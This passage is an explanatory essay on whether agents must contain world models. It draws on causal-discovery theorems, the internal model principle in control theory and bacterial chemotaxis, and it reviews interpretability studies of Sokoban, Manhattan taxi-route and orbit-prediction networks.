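An observer who knows the payoffs and the list of variables can use a perfect agent's decisions to recover the graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff. This holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions that depend on exact coincidences. For example, a fan that made the temperature swing more widely without changing its average would not affect decisions that depended only on the average. If the agent is imperfect, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

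### Reading causes from a change of decision

Suppose the gardener learns that someone will wedge the vent open with probability $q$ and otherwise run the heater. The overall chance of frost is then $0.7q$, and covering the seedlings is the better choice when this is above 0.5, or when $q$ is above 5/7 (about 0.71). An observer who varies $q$ sees the gardener switch from leaving the seedlings bare to covering them at that value. Dividing 0.5 by the switching point gives 0.7, the chance of frost with the vent open.

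If frost is unlikely to begin with, the observer mixes in a cooler that guarantees frost instead of a heater that prevents it. Three switching points are enough for this greenhouse:

| State of the vent | Mixed with | Gardener switches at | Chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedged open | Heater | $q = 5/7$ | 0.7 |
| Wedged shut | Cooler | $q = 5/9$ | 0.1 |
| Left alone | Cooler | $q = 2/3$ | 0.25 |

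Because wedging the vent changes the chance of frost, the observer can conclude that the vent affects frost. If the vent is open with probability $a$, then $0.7a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.25$, so $a$ is 0.25. The observer can therefore work out how often the vent is open from the gardener's decisions, even though the gardener's payoff depends on the vent only through frost. In a larger graph, the observer works back in the same way from the direct causes of the payoff to their causes.

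The general method compares two decisions. Let $\Delta(\sigma)$ be the expected advantage of one decision over the other under an intervention $\sigma$, and let $\sigma'$ be an intervention that fixes every variable and makes the other decision best. At the switching point the two decisions are equally good, so

$$q\,\Delta(\sigma) + (1-q)\,\Delta(\sigma') = 0.$$

The observer can calculate $\Delta(\sigma')$ from the payoffs alone and then solve for $\Delta(\sigma)$. With the heater running, covering the seedlings is £10 worse than leaving them bare. A switch at 5/7 then means that covering is £4 better when the vent is open, which corresponds to a 0.7 chance of frost.

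A gardener who may fall short by up to £1 a night could switch anywhere between 0.64 and 0.79, so the observer's estimate would lie between 0.64 and 0.78. If the limit were 10p, the estimate would lie between 0.693 and 0.707. The looser limit can also hide weak causes. If wedging the vent changed the chance of frost only from 0.69 to 0.70, the observer might not be able to tell from the less careful gardener's switches that the vent mattered.

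The mixing probability serves the same purpose here as the number of openings in the arm-raising goals. The gardener never receives a new goal, so an agent with only one task can reveal a detailed model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt demonstrated the procedure on simulated decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. Their everyday example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor must assess them well without first trying random decisions, and so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem requires an agent to cope with every possible mixture of changes to every relevant variable, which no doctor can do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model.

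### Why success at every goal can leave the causes unknown

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more information than coping with new goals. Their example has two variables, $X$ and $Y$, that change in the same time step, with $X$ affecting $Y$. An agent with the transition probabilities can work out an optimal policy for every goal. But almost any set of transition probabilities that is consistent with $X$ affecting $Y$ is also consistent with $Y$ affecting $X$.

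The greenhouse shows how this can happen. Its two variables occur together with the following probabilities:

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Vent open | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Vent shut | 0.075 | 0.675 |

These probabilities fit the explanation that the vent lets in cold air. They fit equally well if frost arrives on a quarter of nights regardless of the vent, ice forces the vent open on 70% of frosty nights, and the vent is open on 10% of other nights. If the probabilities for the next night are the same whatever an agent does, each policy is as likely to achieve a given goal under one explanation as under the other. The same policy can therefore be optimal for every goal under both.

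Once someone wedges the vent open, the right policy depends on which story is true. If the vent causes frost, the chance of frost rises to 0.7 and the gardener should cover the seedlings. If frost moves the vent, the chance stays at 0.25 and the gardener should leave them bare. Even a very long record of the undisturbed greenhouse wouldn't show which policy to choose. Richens and Everitt therefore say that learning to adapt contains a hidden problem of causal discovery.

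If wedging the vent were one of the agent's own actions, the transition probabilities would include the result, and the agent's choices among suitable goals would reveal it. The extra information concerns changes that the agent can't make. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information and leave open exactly how much a goal-conditioned agent needs.

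Richens and Everitt also give the ranking some support from the other direction, by proving that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any payoff that depends on the same variables. So an agent that handles every change while doing one task has enough information for many other tasks. However, their theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment. It can't show that a robot must know how often a push opens a door, because in their setting a push can't affect the payoff by moving the door.

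*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction for perfect agents. Its method can handle an autonomous car that changes the traffic around it, for example, but it doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly changes. Those probabilities are a large part of what a world model has to contain in this debate, so the extension doesn't simply combine the two kinds of theorem. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) also applies the results to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments.

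*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead starts with a causal model. Its planner isn't told which change has occurred, so it keeps probabilities for both the possible changes and the hidden states. This shows how a causal model can help an agent adapt, but not that an agent needs one.

### Cancelling a whole class of disturbances

A controller usually has to cope with a much narrower range of changes than Richens and Everitt's agent. An older result, the internal model principle, relates what a controller must contain to the disturbances it has to cancel. Wonham and Francis (1976) proved it for linear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*. If a controller completely removes the error for every disturbance in some class, and keeps doing so when the parameters of the plant (the thing it controls) shift slightly, then it must use feedback from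 the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

Consider a room that should be at 20 degrees but settles at 16 without heating because of a draught. Each unit of heating adds one degree. Every hour, the controller adds half of the remaining shortfall to a stored number, and sets the heating to that number:

| Hour | Stored number | Temperature | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
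| 1 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 19.75 | 0.25 |

The number approaches 4 and the temperature approaches 20. Engineers call this integral control because the stored number is a running total of past errors. If the draught lowered the temperature by nine degrees instead, the number would approach 9. If the heater weakened so that each unit added only 0.8 degrees, the number would rise to 5 and still cancel the four-degree draught. The number stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, so the controller can't settle at the wrong temperature. With this rule, it fails to settle only if the heater is at least four times as strong as expected.

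A controller that reacts only to the present error can't do this. If it supplied three units of heating for every degree of shortfall, the room would settle at 19 degrees rather than 20, because at 20 the heating would be off. Reacting more strongly would shrink the error but not remove it. The precision temperature controllers that Kennaway cited as having no apparent model combine three kinds of feedback, and Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that only the integral kind removes the error completely.

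At exactly 20 degrees, the controller's reading is the same whether the draught would lower the temperature by four degrees or nine, but the heating has to be different, so the controller must use a stored number to set it. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag writes that the internal model produces a "best guess" of the disturbance from the error.

The class of disturbances determines how much the controller must store. One number is enough to reproduce a constant disturbance. If heat from sunlight rises and falls on a daily cycle, the controller must produce an opposite cycle even while the reading stays at 20. It needs two numbers, such as the cycle's current value and its rate of change, and a rule for updating them with the 24-hour period built in. With these, it can cancel a daily cycle of any strength and timing.

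The requirement that control survive changes to the plant also matters, because a heater fixed at four units would handle the original draught perfectly but fail if the draught changed or the heater weakened. Sontag also points out that good regulation alone does not imply a model, since a system whose output is zero whatever happens doesn't need one. An example is a perfectly insulated room when the outdoor temperature changes.

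Engineers call the stored number an internal model, but it isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. A stored 4 could mean a four-degree draught and a heater that adds one degree per unit, or a 3.2-degree draught and a heater that adds 0.8. The number gives the heating required, but not the strength of the draught or the effect of one more unit of heating.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find the assumptions of an abstract version of the principle restrictive. This version assumes that the controller stops responding to the plant once the system is on target. That assumption fails when noise keeps disturbing the system and the target is a range, since the controller must continue reacting to keep the system inside it. An ordinary thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 21 degrees also keeps reacting, so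 this version doesn't require it to store a running total. Baltieri and colleagues add that the model may be only a correspondence that a designer can draw between controller and environment, not a separate mechanism inside the controller. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says that the principle represents only a "primitive" form of intelligence.

### Integral control in a bacterium

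The bacterium *Escherichia coli* senses chemicals as it swims, and its receptors help it steer towards attractants. When the concentration of an attractant changes, receptor activity changes too, but it returns to its earlier level if the new concentration stays constant, so the bacterium can detect the next change. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) describes how two enzymes produce this adaptation, one by adding small chemical groups to the receptors and the other by removing them. The paper's model adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration.

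Sontag finds an integral controller in a simplified mathematical model of this system. Let $A$ be the receptor activity and $A_0$ its resting level. The combined concentration of bound and unbound receptors in the model, $B$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = A_0 - A.$$

So $B$ is a running total of the error, like the stored number in the heating controller. It stops changing only when activity is back at its resting level, whatever the background concentration.

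Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, cite theoretical and experimental evidence that this precision survives dramatic changes in the amounts of the proteins involved and in their reaction rates. The internal model principle assumes this kind of robustness. But the principle concerns perfect adaptation, and *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. A cell with near-perfect adaptation might not need an exact integral controller.

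The guarantee also applies only while the concentration stays constant. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a swimming bacterium changes its own input by moving, which can keep its sensors away from their resting state. The running total lets the bacterium adjust to very different surroundings, but it doesn't map where the food is or predict where a turn will lead.

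### When many environments require little or nothing

The greenhouse gardener and the heating controller can each face infinitely many environments. The gardener's decisions reveal a whole causal model, while the controller needs only one stored number and a rule that is the same for every room. Under the definition of breadth given earlier, the controller's competence across all those rooms reveals nothing about any particular room, because the same policy works in every one. After a few hours the stored number depends on the room, but only because the controller has been correcting its own errors there.

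The gardener has no such opportunity, because Richens and Everitt require a good decision as soon as the change occurs. Suppose instead that someone wedges the vent open for a year, and we measure the gardener's average loss over that year. The gardener could tally the frosts each morning and cover the seedlings if it had frozen on most nights so far. The gardener could follow this rule without knowing what caused the frosts, and it would soon do well in almost any greenhouse where the chance of frost stayed constant.

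Richens and Everitt argue that knowing which change has occurred only makes the agent's task easier, so whatever an agent needs when it knows the change, it also needs when it doesn't. This holds if the agent can't learn from the new environment before its performance counts. The gardener who counts frosts gets the missing information from the new environment, and so can start without a causal model. If the vent changed every night, the count would be far less useful.

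Feedback isn't necessary if one action is best everywhere. If the cover is free and does no harm on mild nights, the gardener can cover the seedlings every evening, whether the greenhouse is in Norway or Morocco and whatever happens to the vent. The theorem's second condition excludes this case. Ceriscioli and Mohan confirm that an agent needs no causal model to cope with changes that never alter the best policy.

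A robot vacuum cleaner that works in thousands of homes doesn't need a model of any of them if turning away from whatever it bumps into cleans every home well enough. But if it had to avoid every fragile vase on its first trip through a new home, it would need to predict what a bump would do before touching anything.

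## What a single task still requires an agent to know

The argument from breadth is that a rich set of tasks makes a world model necessary. It does not follow that an agent with one unchanging task never needs a world model. Harwood and colleagues' result about agents with a single reward provides a precise test of whether such an agent can do without one.

### Forty-six bits from one reward

Suppose a robot operates in a house with 20 states and five actions, and its reward depends only on its current state. Its policy is a table listing one action for each state. There are $5^{20}$ such tables, or about 95 trillion. An observer knows nothing about the house, so they treat every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Then someone tells the observer which table is optimal.

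By the formula given earlier, this information amounts to exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, or about 46, for any non-constant reward. This holds whether the robot's score adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, discounts later rewards or averages them over time.

The proof shows that each table is best in an equal share of the possible houses. Learning which table is best therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in $5^{20}$, equivalent to halving them about 46 times.

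To see why the shares are equal, suppose the actions are five buttons, and tables A and B press different buttons in some states. Any house where A is best can be rewired by swapping what the two tables' buttons do in each state where the tables disagree. B then gets the same results in the rewired house as A got in the original, so B is best there. This pairs every house where A is best with one where B is best. The swap only exchanges entries in the list of probabilities, so it preserves volume, and the two groups of houses are the same size.

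Rewiring works because the reward depends only on the sequence of states. Harwood and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover goals that require particular actions, such as the arm-raising goals.

The proof also has to show that ties are rare. The difference between two tables' scores is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. A single house where the scores differ rules out the first possibility. For example, in one of the states where the tables disagree, A's button might always lead to the best-rewarded state, while every other button in the house leads to a random state. Ties still exist, as in a house where all five buttons do the same thing, but the observer's starting assumptions give them zero probability.

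Each state contributes 2.3 bits, just enough to name the best of five actions. The policy doesn't show how much better that action is, which action comes second or how likely any result is. A full description of the house would take over 12,000 bits, with each probability written to two decimal places. Each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible results whose probabilities add up to 1, so there are 100 × 19 = 1,900 probabilities to specify.

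The figure of 46 bits also depends on how little the observer knew beforehand. Suppose a thermostat has two actions and 20 possible readings, ten on each side of its setting. By the formula, its policy carries 20 bits. But under the uniform prior, a heater that warms the room at 17 degrees and cools it at 18 is as likely as one that always warms it. If we already know that the heater has the same effect at every reading, the policy gives us only one bit, whether the heater warms or cools. If we also know that it warms, the policy gives us no new information. Harwood and colleagues show that the figure of $n \log_2 m$ holds for any prior that is symmetric between the actions in each state, and that no prior can give more on average.

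A single task can therefore require a policy to carry information about the environment. The exact amount is known under idealised conditions, which include an optimal, deterministic policy without memory and a fully visible environment. How much a nearly optimal policy must carry is not yet known.

### Why a myopic agent reveals comparisons but no probabilities

This result may seem to contradict Richens and colleagues, who prove that an agent can be perfect at every myopic goal without revealing an informative bound on any transition probability. Both theorems apply to the goal "Be in the kitchen or the hall at the next step", because Harwood and colleagues' theorem covers a reward that counts after a single step, provided that the robot might start in any state. A perfect policy for this goal therefore carries 46 bits, but by Richens and colleagues' theorem, an observer can't use it to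 get an informative bound on even one of the 1,900 numbers.

Both are right, because a comparison can be informative without determining either of the quantities compared. Suppose a robot can push or kick a door, and an observer considers every pair of success probabilities equally likely. Learning that pushing works better gives the observer one bit of information. The observer's best estimate for pushing rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and for kicking it falls to 0.33. But pushing might still work only 1% of the time, if kicking is even worse. About 0.28 of the bit is information about the probability for pushing alone, another 0.28 is about the probability for kicking alone, and the rest is only about how the two compare.

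Richens and colleagues prove their myopic theorem with environments in which all actions have the same effects. Such ties have zero probability in the other proof, but the myopic theorem doesn't depend on them. Imagine a house where, 99% of the time, a fixed lottery picks the next state whatever the robot does, and the robot's action works as it does in the real house only in the remaining 1%. If pushing was more likely than kicking to bring about some result, it still is, though by a hundredth of the margin. The best action for every myopic goal stays the same, and there are no new ties. But we can choose the lottery so that any given transition has almost any probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and we can widen that range by making the robot's actions matter less often.

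An observer with a uniform prior would think such a house very unlikely, so the policy can still shift the observer's estimates. In the house with 20 states, a given action has an average chance of 5% of leading to a particular state. After learning that a perfect robot uses the action to reach that state, the observer should raise the estimate to about 11%. The 46 bits measure the average of such shifts, but a bound would have to hold in every possible house, including the unlikely ones.

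### What a longer horizon adds

Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary once goals have several steps. But a long horizon alone isn't enough, because an optimal policy for a single reward contains the same 46 bits whether the robot acts for two steps or a thousand.

It also doesn't bound any transition probability. We can adapt the house with the lottery so that, in the 1% of cases when the robot's action matters, the action listed in a given table leads to the state with the highest reward and any other action leads to the state with the lowest. The table is then the only optimal policy over any number of steps, because a wrong action risks losing reward and never leads to a later gain. The lottery can again give a chosen transition almost any probability.

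A longer horizon instead changes what the best action depends on. If only the next step counts, the best action in a given state depends on what the five actions do there, which is 95 numbers. If later steps count too, it may depend on all 1,900, because a door that looks good now may lead to a slippery staircase. The robot's choice still conveys at most about 2.3 bits, but finding the right one may require much more information.

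Even so, the robot may never need to estimate the 1,900 numbers. It can learn by trial and error how well each action in each state tends to turn out in the long run. For this house, that means storing 100 scores. The robot can then pick the action with the highest score in its current state, without predicting where that action leads.

A single long-running job can, however, reveal a transition probability if the agent keeps facing the same uncertainty in different circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot's only job is to arrive as early as possible on average. Its direct route goes through a sticky door. Each push takes a minute and works with probability $p$, so getting through takes $1/p$ minutes on average. The robot can also take a detour, and a sign shows how many extra minutes that will add that day. If $p$ is 0.3, the door takes 3.3 minutes on average, so the robot should take the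 detour when the sign shows three minutes or fewer and push the door when it shows four or more. An observer who sees this pattern can conclude that $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.33.

This robot has one goal, and it needs to know roughly how often the door opens to achieve it. The lottery example doesn't apply, because the observer already knows how long the detour takes and that the door behaves the same way every day. Harwood and colleagues' calculation leaves out this kind of knowledge, because under a uniform prior the probabilities in different states are unrelated.

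### Hidden state

A robot that can't see everything may also have to predict how things change while it isn't looking. Suppose its only job is to fetch a cat, and it has time to search just one building. It heard the cat in the shed at noon. Each hour, the cat has a 20% chance of leaving the shed for the garage, where it stays.

| Hours since noon | Chance that the cat is still in the shed | Best place to look |
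|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Shed |
| 2 | 0.64 | Shed |
| 3 | 0.51 | Shed |
| 4 | 0.41 | Garage |

An observer who knows that the cat never comes back can work out from the robot's switch between three and four hours that the cat's hourly chance of leaving is between 0.16 and 0.21. The number of hours serves the same purpose here as the length of the detour. The robot also has to remember when it heard the cat. If it could see into both buildings, it would need neither the memory nor the estimate.

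But hidden state makes the environment harder for an observer to recover. If the cat might wander back to the shed, many combinations of the two chances would produce the same switch. Nayebi explains that when an agent can't see the state, its chance of success is a mixture over all the hidden states that fit its observations, and different hidden dynamics can look identical on every goal up to a given depth. For this reason, Nayebi shows that agents need predictions about future observations but doesn't claim that an observer can recover the hidden transition probabilities.

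Some hidden facts don't affect what an agent should do. Cifuentes gives an extreme case in which every state looks the same to the agent, and its optimal policies need not depend on the transition probabilities. Hidden state makes prediction necessary only when the best action depends on what the agent can't see.

### When there are too many situations to memorise

The theorems allow an agent to be a giant lookup table, but a real agent has limited memory. It could instead store good responses to some situations and, in a new situation, copy the response to the stored one that looks most similar. This works well if similar situations require similar actions and the new situation is always close to a stored one. If there are too many situations to cover, and small differences between them change the best action, the agent will often copy the wrong response. It must instead work out what situation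 it is in and calculate a response.

This argument is informal and supports a weaker conclusion than the theorems do. Working out the present situation requires only a record of the current state. Calculating a response may require predicting what actions will do, but a short rule might be enough, as it may be for the robot vacuum cleaner.

The puzzle game Sokoban is much less forgiving. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Even without walls, an 8 × 8 grid has over 17 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and a player on separate squares. The rules and the objective never change, but no agent could memorise a response to every position.

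Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a neural network that had learned the game from 250 million steps of trial and error. Nobody gave it the rules or a component for predicting the results of moves. The network keeps a set of internal activations for each square of the board, and the researchers trained probes to read two facts from them: whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction; and whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

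They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both false alarms and misses. In the second of the network's three layers, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions in which a box might move. Probes of the same size that were given only the square itself on the board scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the scores from the board only to about 0.4. The
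 high scores therefore came from information that the network had computed, and not from the probes solving the puzzle themselves.

The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revised them when they failed. In one puzzle it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. It then switched to a longer route.

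A probe might read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activations. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, then made the activations represent the short route as unused and the first move of the long route as planned. They counted a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size in random directions. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type.

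| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Random change | Box takes the long route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore affect what the network does. Another experiment is hard to explain if the network only stores memorised responses. In 200 puzzles, the obvious first push put a box on its target but blocked a corridor leading to another box. The network solved none of them when it had to move at once, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. The board did not change while it waited, so the improvement must have come from further computation.

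These plans predict what will happen if the network acts as it intends, whereas a world model must also cover actions it won't take. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by partly reverse-engineering a Sokoban network that also learned without an explicit model. The connections that extend this network's plans encode how each possible move changes a position, and the paper describes them as part of a learned transition model. When a planned route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge.

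Training on one game can therefore produce both a partial world model and a way of planning with it, but this doesn't prove that every good Sokoban player needs them. Sokoban belongs to a class of very hard computational problems, but that result concerns boards of any size, and rules of thumb might do well on small ones. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to Sokoban because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

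The game's difficulty also has little to do with how much there is to know about its dynamics. The effect of one push can be described in a sentence, and chance plays no part. It is much harder to foresee where 30 pushes will lead. A hard task may therefore put more pressure on an agent to plan with a model than to have a large one.

### Breadth as one route among several

If breadth means having many goals, it is neither sufficient nor necessary for needing a world model. A robot can carry out a million instructions by wandering, while the delivery robot has only one goal but must know how often a door opens. One could still call the delivery robot's task broad because it faces many detours, and the Sokoban network's because it faces many puzzles, but then having a single job no longer automatically exempts an agent from needing a world model.

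An agent's best actions can depend on their likely effects because the agent has a rich set of goals, because circumstances vary within a single job, or because it has to anticipate hidden changes. An agent with limited memory may also have to calculate the right actions because it can't store them all. The thermostat faces none of these conditions, even if its dial has many settings.

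## Trained agents and animals that do well with weak models

Catching a high ball looks like a more demanding test of whether agents need models than regulating temperature, since nobody expects a thermostat to predict anything. The fielder has to be in the right place when the ball comes down, and gravity, wind and spin all affect where that is.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

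Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and travels 15 metres per second towards the fielder, so that it comes down 60 metres from the batter. The fielder watches the ball and notices how steeply they have to look up. We can measure this steepness as the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, three fielders who stand still see the following:

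| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (too close) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 m (where the ball lands) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 m (too far back) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The steepness of a fielder's line of sight to the ball rises at a constant rate only if the fielder is in the right place to catch it. The fielder should run back if the rise speeds up and forward if it slows down. Psychologists have long suggested that people catch balls in roughly this way.

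The method works even when the ball doesn't follow a neat arc, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. Let $h$ be the ball's height above eye level and $d$ its distance from the fielder, so the steepness is $h/d$. If the fielder runs so that $h/d$ keeps rising steadily, it can't approach zero as the ball drops to eye level. Since $h$ does approach zero, $d$ must too, so the ball reaches the fielder. This reasoning requires no assumptions about gravity, wind or spin.

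A fielder who can catch in all these conditions may therefore have no information about any of them. Like the heating controller's rule, the fielder's rule needs only continuous feedback.

However, the rule doesn't help if the fielder has to close their eyes after the first second, or call out at once which team-mate should go for the ball. Both tasks require predicting where the ball will land. People can often do this roughly, so real fielders may well have some kind of model, but they don't need it to catch the ball.

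### Hidden state in agents with one task

We can write down the fielder's rule and check what it depends on. A trained neural network is harder to inspect, so researchers usually rely on probes. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but the network may not use it. A probe can also fail because the information is there in a form it can't decode. A failed probe can't refute the theorems, since they concern what an observer could work out from a policy.

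Allchin (2026) took unusual care over both problems in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. Each agent learned a single task by trial and error. In one of the simplest tasks, zeros and ones appear one at a time, and the agent wins if the number of ones is even at the end. The agent chooses about half of the symbols and chance decides the rest. The agent sees every symbol but has to keep track for itself of whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it has kept track, it can always win when it chooses the last symbol, so the best possible chance of winning is 75%, against 50% for random play.

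Allchin generated 153 tasks of this general type, with three to seven hidden states, and trained five agents on each. The table below sorts the tasks by the agents' average results. "State recovered" means that a probe closed at least half the gap in accuracy between always guessing the most common state and being right every time.

| | Score at least 85% of the best possible | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
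| State recovered | 26 | 21 |
| State not recovered | 2 | 104 |

Agents did well on 28 tasks, and probes failed to recover the state on only two of those. The probes probably didn't cause the failures on the other tasks, because a more flexible probe still failed on 103 of the 106 tasks where the simple one failed. The networks also had enough capacity to represent the state, since networks of the same type did so when Allchin trained them to report it.

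This is evidence against the idea that an agent with one narrow task can usually succeed without keeping track of much. But Allchin kept only tasks in which the best possible play beat random play by a clear margin. That excluded the tasks on which we would expect agents to succeed while tracking nothing, such as making the pattern 0010 appear somewhere in the sequence, where random play does as well as anything.

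The 21 tasks with a recovered state and a lower score show the opposite problem, where an agent may have a good record of the current state and still act badly. In a related task, the sequence had to end in 101, and probes read the state well from the trained agents. Allchin then edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's next action changed to match. It did so 4% to 47% of the time, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, the targeted edits did no better than random ones, so those agents may not have been using the decoded state.

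Making a task harder can also widen a small difference in scores. In another task, the symbols spelled out a binary number that had to be divisible by five, and one step in ten gave the agent a clue to the current remainder. Some agents also had to predict the clues during training. On sequences of ordinary length, these agents scored 0.93 of the best possible and the others 0.90, and probes read the first group's state somewhat more accurately. On sequences two to four times as long as any in training, the first group scored 0.80 and the others 0.61, although the first group's results varied a lot between runs.

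### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known example of good performance with a weak world model is a network that gives directions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn routes between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, a network had to produce a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". The street map has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million possible pairs of start and destination.

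One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new journeys, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional wrong turns didn't explain these errors. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they did this on one turn in ten, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 6% of the time. The researchers concluded that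 the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

This conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside it. The table compares the three networks. An intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the activations at least 90% of the time. The streets column shows how often a probe found the correct next intersection after a legal move.

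| Training routes | Valid routes with detours on 10% of turns | Readable intersections | Streets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Of these measures, the streets column comes closest to testing for a world model, because it concerns where a move leads and not just where the taxi is.

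Beckmann and colleagues also showed that the random-walk network uses its map. When they edited its activations to represent a different intersection one move from the destination, the network chose the move that would have been right from there in 93% of test cases. Substituting a random intersection produced that move only 8% of the time. A standard probe could read the taxi's position with 98% accuracy, but edits based on that probe succeeded at most 59% of the time. This suggests that the information a probe reads most easily may differ somewhat from what the network relies on.

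The random-walk network produced bad routes because it lost track of its location, although the routes alone would suggest that its map was wrong. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and on long, unusual rides the signal for the current intersection weakens. The network may then make a move that would be legal at another intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

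The two networks trained on shortest routes are better examples of a weak model, but how weak they are depends on the measure. Vafa and colleagues' probe of the first network identified the current intersection 91% of the time, averaged over positions in rides. The table shows how many separate intersections can be read reliably, using a different method.

The task covered 21 million journeys, which is a lot of goals, so narrowness is a poor explanation for these networks' weak maps. A perfect set of shortest routes would reveal every street that is the quickest way between its two ends. Much of the map is therefore probably recoverable from the first network's ordinary routes, even though probes find little of it inside the network. However, the network couldn't work out where it was after a strange series of turns. Once a detour is over, the rest of the ride is just another journey between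 two intersections, but the network isn't told its new starting point, and training on shortest routes gave it almost no practice at finding out.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of route variety, because the random-walk network was much larger than the first network and learned from 4.7 billion symbols of text rather than 120 million. The network trained on altered street lengths was the same size as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet it handled detours no better than the first. This suggests that more data of the same kind wouldn't have been enough, but the quantity of data may still have played a part.

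### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance between them. The search instead found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, with terms such as the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

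They chose this test partly because probes have limits. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. The result may also depend on how the researcher describes the state. In the board game Othello, for instance, probe results depended on whether the description of the board changed with whose turn it was. Further training also has a weakness, because a network might contain the forces in a form that the extra training fails to exploit.

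Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing told the network which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added during training. They then varied how many past positions a network could see and measured how well probes recovered two sets of quantities, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

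| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

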